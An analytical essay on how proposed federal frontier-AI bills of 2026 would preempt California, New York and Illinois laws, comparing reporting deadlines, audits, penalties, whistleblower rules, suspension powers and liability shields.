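A federal bill can impose many duties on AI developers and still leave some developers with fewer than they had, because it can also cancel state laws. Suppose a state requires incident reports within 72 hours and Congress passes a bill that requires them within 15 days. The bill creates a new reporting duty for developers in states with no such law. For developers in the first state, the deadline stays at 72 hours if the state law survives, and they get 12 extra days if it doesn't.

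### Floors and ceilings

Preemption is express when Congress includes a clause in a statute specifying which state laws it displaces. Judges sometimes find preemption without such a clause, for example when a company cannot obey both the federal and state laws, but a clause makes the result easier to predict.

Federal law can set a minimum, which leaves state duties in place, or a maximum, which can remove them. The federal minimum wage requires employers to pay at least $7.25 an hour, and states may require more, as about thirty do. By contrast, since 1976 Congress has barred states from imposing safety requirements on medical devices that differ from or add to the federal ones. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that this clause also blocked lawsuits by patients injured by individually approved devices, because a jury's verdict would amount to a state requirement. A preemption clause written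 with regulators in mind can therefore also remove claims under general law, so its exceptions matter as much as the clause itself.

### Why the December 2025 order could not preempt

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Negotiators had already tried shortening it to five years. That November, President Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI, and on 11 December he signed an order called *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*.

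The president could not displace state law by signing the order. The Constitution makes itself, treaties and federal laws supreme over state law, and an executive order has legal force only when the president uses a power that the Constitution or Congress gave him. In 1952 the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's order seizing the steel mills because he had no such power. Congress has not given anyone a general power to cancel state AI laws.

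Trump therefore ordered officials to use their existing powers. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome laws. The department could withhold some broadband grants from states that had them. The order also called for a recommendation to Congress on preempting state laws that conflict with the administration's policy (Mitchell, 2026, *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*).

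The task force can win only by showing that a state law is already invalid. It can argue that state AI laws burden commerce between states, but in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on pork from closely confined pigs, most of which live in other states. The First Amendment is the more serious threat to SB 53. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report on how they moderate content. A developer could make a similar argument against having to publish its safety framework.

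The results have been modest. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined xAI's suit against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms, and Colorado's legislators replaced the law in May, before the court ruled. SB 53 still took effect three weeks after the order, and legislators in Illinois and New York went ahead with their own laws in 2026. A baseline for 2029 should treat all three frontier laws as very probably in force, with perhaps a 15% chance that a court has struck down some of their disclosure duties. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) concludes that displacing state AI laws will require a bipartisan compromise in Congress.

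### The June draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan offered such a compromise on 4 June 2026. Their 269-page discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, would preempt state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call (2026) reported that Trahan had drawn significant criticism over preemption. Much of the draft concerns jobs, research and cybersecurity. Its duties for frontier developers closely follow the state laws (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

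The largest addition is a review that large developers would need every six months from an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by CAISI. Illinois's auditors will check whether a developer kept its own promises. The licensed reviewers would also judge whether its safeguards were adequate, meaning that the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. There is no accepted method for that comparison, so two honest reviewers could easily disagree about the same model.

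The draft also defines reportable incidents more broadly. Under the state laws, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, whereas the draft counts any loss of control. The break-in at Hugging Face would very probably have qualified. The draft also counts any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures", which, read literally, would include every successful jailbreak, so developers could have been filing reports almost continuously.

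In return, states would lose the power to enforce laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. They could still enforce generally applicable laws and rules on what companies do with a model after deployment. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) described the draft as leaving the state frontier laws in place, but the Future of Privacy Forum expects those laws to be among the most affected. The draft's heading for the section, "Federalization of State laws", supports the Forum's view. Roll Call reports that the draft would also displace California's AB 2013, on disclosing training data, and part of SB 942, on identifying AI-generated content.

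The line between development and deployment would cause disputes. A state could probably still regulate how a company offers a chatbot to the public. But if the company could comply with a rule only by retraining the model, it would argue that the state was regulating development.

For some developers, the draft would remove duties without adding any. SB 53's basic duties on model reports and incidents apply regardless of revenue, so they cover a laboratory that has raised $5 billion and sells nothing. The draft defines a frontier developer as a company with more than $50 million in revenue the year before. The laboratory would therefore have no federal duties of this kind, and California could not enforce its own duties for three years.

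### The FRONTIER Act of July

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the frontier part as a separate bill on 23 July. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes it as part of the same broader framework. The House referred it to two committees that day, and LegiScan's September record shows no later action (*US HB9925*, 2026).

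The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers, and each higher tier includes the duties of the tiers below it. The second and third tiers are measured over 36 months.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Report on each new model; report incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a framework; yearly compliance audit; register and pay a fee |
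| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Assessment of its safeguards by a licensed organisation at least every six months |

The bottom tier has no revenue requirement, so a laboratory with no sales would have federal duties. The sponsors also dropped the item on failed mitigation measures but kept the one on loss of control, which does not require an injury.

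For companies that SB 53 already covers, the bill's most important addition may be a power to write rules. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, whereas the state laws let each developer decide what to promise. If those minimums were demanding, a developer could no longer satisfy the law with a weak framework. But the commerce secretary would choose the under secretary without a Senate vote, and the bill authorises no money for the office. The June draft had authorised $100 million a year for CAISI.

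The preemption clause is narrower in subject than June's and has no end date. It covers state requirements on disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, where they concern catastrophic risk. States could still apply general laws that don't target AI developers, regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors and set terms for the AI they buy. California's rule on training data would probably survive. The clause also seems to allow heavier rules than the ones it displaces. A state could probably still pass a duty of reasonable care, like the one in SB 1047, because it is neither a disclosure rule nor an audit rule.

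Which existing laws the clause displaces depends partly on the word "new". No state could adopt or enforce a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers in the three areas. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours the bill, says the clause would take precedence over new state laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as its targets. The word "enforce" supports the summary, since there would be little to enforce if the clause covered only future laws. But a judge could decide that obligations already in state law in 2026 are not new. The July wording has perhaps a two-in-three chance of displacing the three laws. If it did not, large developers would owe the federal duties as well as the state ones.

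If the bill is read as displacing the state duties, those duties would end before some of the federal ones began. If the president signed it on 1 March 2027, California could no longer enforce its disclosure and reporting rules from that day. The federal channel for incident reports would not have to exist until 28 August 2027, and the duty to publish and follow a framework would start on 1 March 2028. Only the federal duty to report on new models would start immediately.

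Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that the bill would preempt state laws immediately, while the market for licensed reviewers would take years to develop. That is probably right about the six-monthly assessments, which would start at least a year after the first licence. The objection overstates the delay for yearly audits, which any competent and financially independent firm could do. An endorsement of the bill on Capitol Releases includes a request that state laws stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. The sponsors could do that fairly easily by ending each state duty on the day its federal equivalent starts.

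The bill would remove some duties permanently. A software company with $2 billion in annual revenue that trained one frontier model and spent $700 million on AI over three years would be a large developer in all three states. It would not meet the bill's $1 billion spending test, so it would lose its duties to have a framework and, from 2028, to undergo the Illinois audit. The bill's ban on false statements covers only knowing falsehoods in model reports. If the bill displaced California's broader ban, a false assurance to a state senator might not break any frontier AI law.

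The bill would also preempt more than it regulates. The federal duties apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold the under secretary could raise but not lower. The preemption clause applies to developers of any AI model. For example, it would bar a state from requiring safety reports on biology models trained with 10^24 operations, and no federal duty would replace that requirement.

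A court could enlarge that gap by striking down the federal disclosure rules under the First Amendment. It would probably leave the rest of the statute standing, including the ban on state rules. The bill has no provision ending preemption if its own duties are struck down.

### The November revision

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to her press release on Targeted News Service. The update would keep stronger state laws and add corrective orders.

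Keeping stronger state laws would turn the ceiling into something close to a floor, but it can be hard to tell which law is stronger. A 72-hour deadline is stricter than a 15-day one, but SB 53's ban on false statements covers more audiences than the July bill's, while the July bill has heavier penalties. Judges could reach opposite results depending on whether they compared single duties or whole statutes, so it would help if the drafters specified which to compare.

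Corrective orders could fill a gap in the July version. Under that version, a licensed organisation that found weak safeguards would recommend changes, and the developer would have 14 days to describe its response. The developer was not clearly required to make the changes, and officials could intervene directly only if the danger was imminent.

### A developer that three states already cover

The comparison below uses a hypothetical company in 2029, when all the enacted state duties will apply. The company has $20 billion in annual revenue and has spent $30 billion on AI over three years. Each column assumes that Congress passed the version it shows early in 2027, that the July wording displaced the state laws, and that the November revision kept July's federal duties.

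| | No federal bill | June draft | July bill | November revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for an ordinary incident report | 72 hours in New York and Illinois, 15 days in California | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside review | Yearly, on compliance | Every six months, on compliance and adequacy | Yearly on compliance; at least every six months on adequacy | As in July |
| Maximum penalty for breaking one framework promise for 30 days | $3 million across the three states | $30 million | $30 million | $30 million, plus any surviving state penalties |
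| Employees who report dangers | California and Illinois rules for frontier developers, plus general state law | New federal protection; the state frontier rules are in doubt | No federal protection; state rules probably survive | State rules survive if stronger; federal protection depends on the final text |

Penalties rise steeply under the federal versions because each day of a continuing breach counts as a separate violation. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that the June version's penalties may be less stringent than the states', which allow up to $3 million for a repeat offence and do not clearly limit a continuing breach to $1 million a day. That could be true of a short breach by a repeat offender. But if judges treat a continuing breach as one violation under state law, the federal maximum exceeds the three states' combined $3 million on the fourth day, and their combined $7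 million for a repeat offence after a week.

In every row except whistleblowing, the July bill requires at least as much of this company as the states do. The June draft would have barred AI companies from retaliating against employees who reported violations of federal AI law, though California and Illinois go further by requiring an anonymous internal channel. The July bill has no such section, and Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that it gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. Any member of the public could report a safety incident to the under secretary, but an employee who saw the company ignore its framework would have no federal channel for reporting it if no incident resulted.

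State employment law reduces this loss. California's rule against punishing employees would probably survive, because it is not obviously about disclosure, audits or incident reports by the developer. California's general whistleblower law also covers reports that an employer has broken a federal statute, so an employee there who reported a breach of the FRONTIER Act would already have some protection.

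### A developer that no state covers

Suppose a company in Texas trains a model past the threshold and does no business in California, New York or Illinois. It earns $100 million a year and has spent $2 billion on AI over three years.

| | No federal bill | June draft | July bill | November revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for an ordinary incident report | None | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
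| Outside review | None | None, since revenue is below $500 million | Yearly, on compliance | Yearly, on compliance |
| Maximum penalty for reporting an incident 30 days late | None | $30 million | $30 million | $30 million |
| Employees who report dangers | General state law | New federal protection | General state law | Depends on the final text |

Every federal requirement in the table would be a new duty for this company, and each later version has stricter deadline and audit requirements than the June draft. The whistleblower section would have mattered more in Texas than in San Francisco, because Texas courts protect private employees mainly when they have refused to commit a crime themselves.

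Whether Congress sets a floor or a ceiling doesn't change the company's present duties, because no state frontier law applies to it. The choice affects only what Texas legislators could do later. Few companies are in this position, so the table for the covered company is the better guide to what a federal bill would change.

### Removing a federal power

The July bill would also displace federal law. It would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last 45 days, and a final order could last 90 days and be renewed. Violating an order could bring a penalty of $10 million a day.

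This procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That exclusivity would give developers relief, because an export letter like the one that took Fable 5 offline would be unenforceable if it rested substantially on such a risk.

An official could choose another ground, because the bill defines catastrophic risk about as narrowly as the state laws do. For example, a secretary who wrote a letter warning that foreign intelligence services might misuse a model could say that the letter concerned something other than catastrophic risk, and a judge would have to decide whether to believe that claim.

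The procedure also would not guarantee prompt judicial review. The developer could request a hearing within the department, which would have to decide within 30 days. Judges could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional claims. The June shutdown lasted 18 days, so a similar one under this bill could also end before any judge considered the evidence.

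### Liability shields

A liability shield removes claims that people would have under general law, usually in return for the protected party meeting some condition. The shield is relief for that party even when the condition is useful, and the removed claims and the condition need to be measured separately.

Under the July bill, a licensed verification organisation could not be sued for losses from a catastrophic risk in a model it had assessed, but developers would remain liable as before. The one exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by the organisation's wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a heavier burden than usual in civil cases. An organisation that had followed the rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. The definition comes from a law that protects makers and distributors of vaccines and other emergency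 medicines.

Under general law, courts rarely let strangers recover purely financial losses from a careless auditor, so a hospital that lost only money would give up little legal protection. But a patient physically harmed because an inspector was careless sometimes has a claim, and that claim would disappear.

The sponsors have a reasonable motive, because a small firm could not insure itself against a disaster and might refuse to enter the market. Liability may also add little to what victims recover, since a reviewer with $20 million in assets could not pay more than that toward a $1 billion disaster. But the threat of losing that $20 million gives the reviewer a reason to be careful, and under the bill the main penalty it would still face is losing its licence. Congress could instead cap liability at a sum that reviewers can insure.

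State legislators have also considered limiting AI developers' liability. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models, and certification would have strengthened a developer's defence in lawsuits over harm. Illinois's SB 3444, from 2026, would have protected frontier developers that published safety reports from liability for disasters they had not caused intentionally or recklessly. Neither bill appears to have become law.

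The Illinois proposal would have shielded large developers from claims for ordinary negligence if they published reports that they already have to publish. This would have been a poor deal for the public, because it would have added no new duty and removed most of a deterrent that is already too weak for the largest disasters.

Certification is easier to defend if it requires more than existing law and the certifier can refuse it. If developers could choose among certifiers, some would probably compete by being lenient. A certificate that creates only a presumption of reasonable care is better for victims than full immunity, because they can still rebut the presumption with evidence.

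### One national rule or many state ones

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors say they want to avoid a patchwork of state regulations, Ripon Advance reports. The current patchwork is not very burdensome, because the three state laws are similar and each lets the state accept an equivalent federal incident report in place of a state one. The sponsors' concern is more convincing for the future, because other states may write quite different laws.

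A better argument for a national rule is that the risks cross state lines. A cyberattack that began with a model released in California could shut down a hospital in Ohio, and Ohio's voters have no say in California's law. A federal duty would also apply to a company in Texas, and federal officials have classified information about weapons and foreign hackers that a state office lacks.

Defenders of state action usually quote Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1932 that a state may serve as a laboratory and try new policies without risk to the rest of the country. The July bill is good evidence for their view, because state laws already contained several of its provisions. Illinois's law included the yearly compliance audit and machine-readable model reports, and both New York's and Illinois's laws included the 72-hour deadline and ownership filings. Virginia has ordered a study of licensed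 verification organisations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Federal drafters would have had much less to copy if Congress had imposed the moratorium proposed in 2025.

Legislators have learned little from the three state laws about what works, because the laws are too similar for a useful comparison, only one is in force, and the incident reports are confidential. So far, the laws have mainly shown which duties developers will accept.

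The Washington Examiner article reports the objection that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". For the largest developers, the July ceiling would be higher than today's state floor in most respects. The harder problem is keeping a ceiling up to date. California's legislators can amend SB 53's outdated definition of an incident next year, but under a permanent ceiling they could not correct a similar mistake in the federal Act. Only Congress could, and it has not yet passed a frontier AI law. A time limit like the one in the June draft would let the states act again if Congress failed to update its statute, and the July bill's federal duties would work just as well with one.
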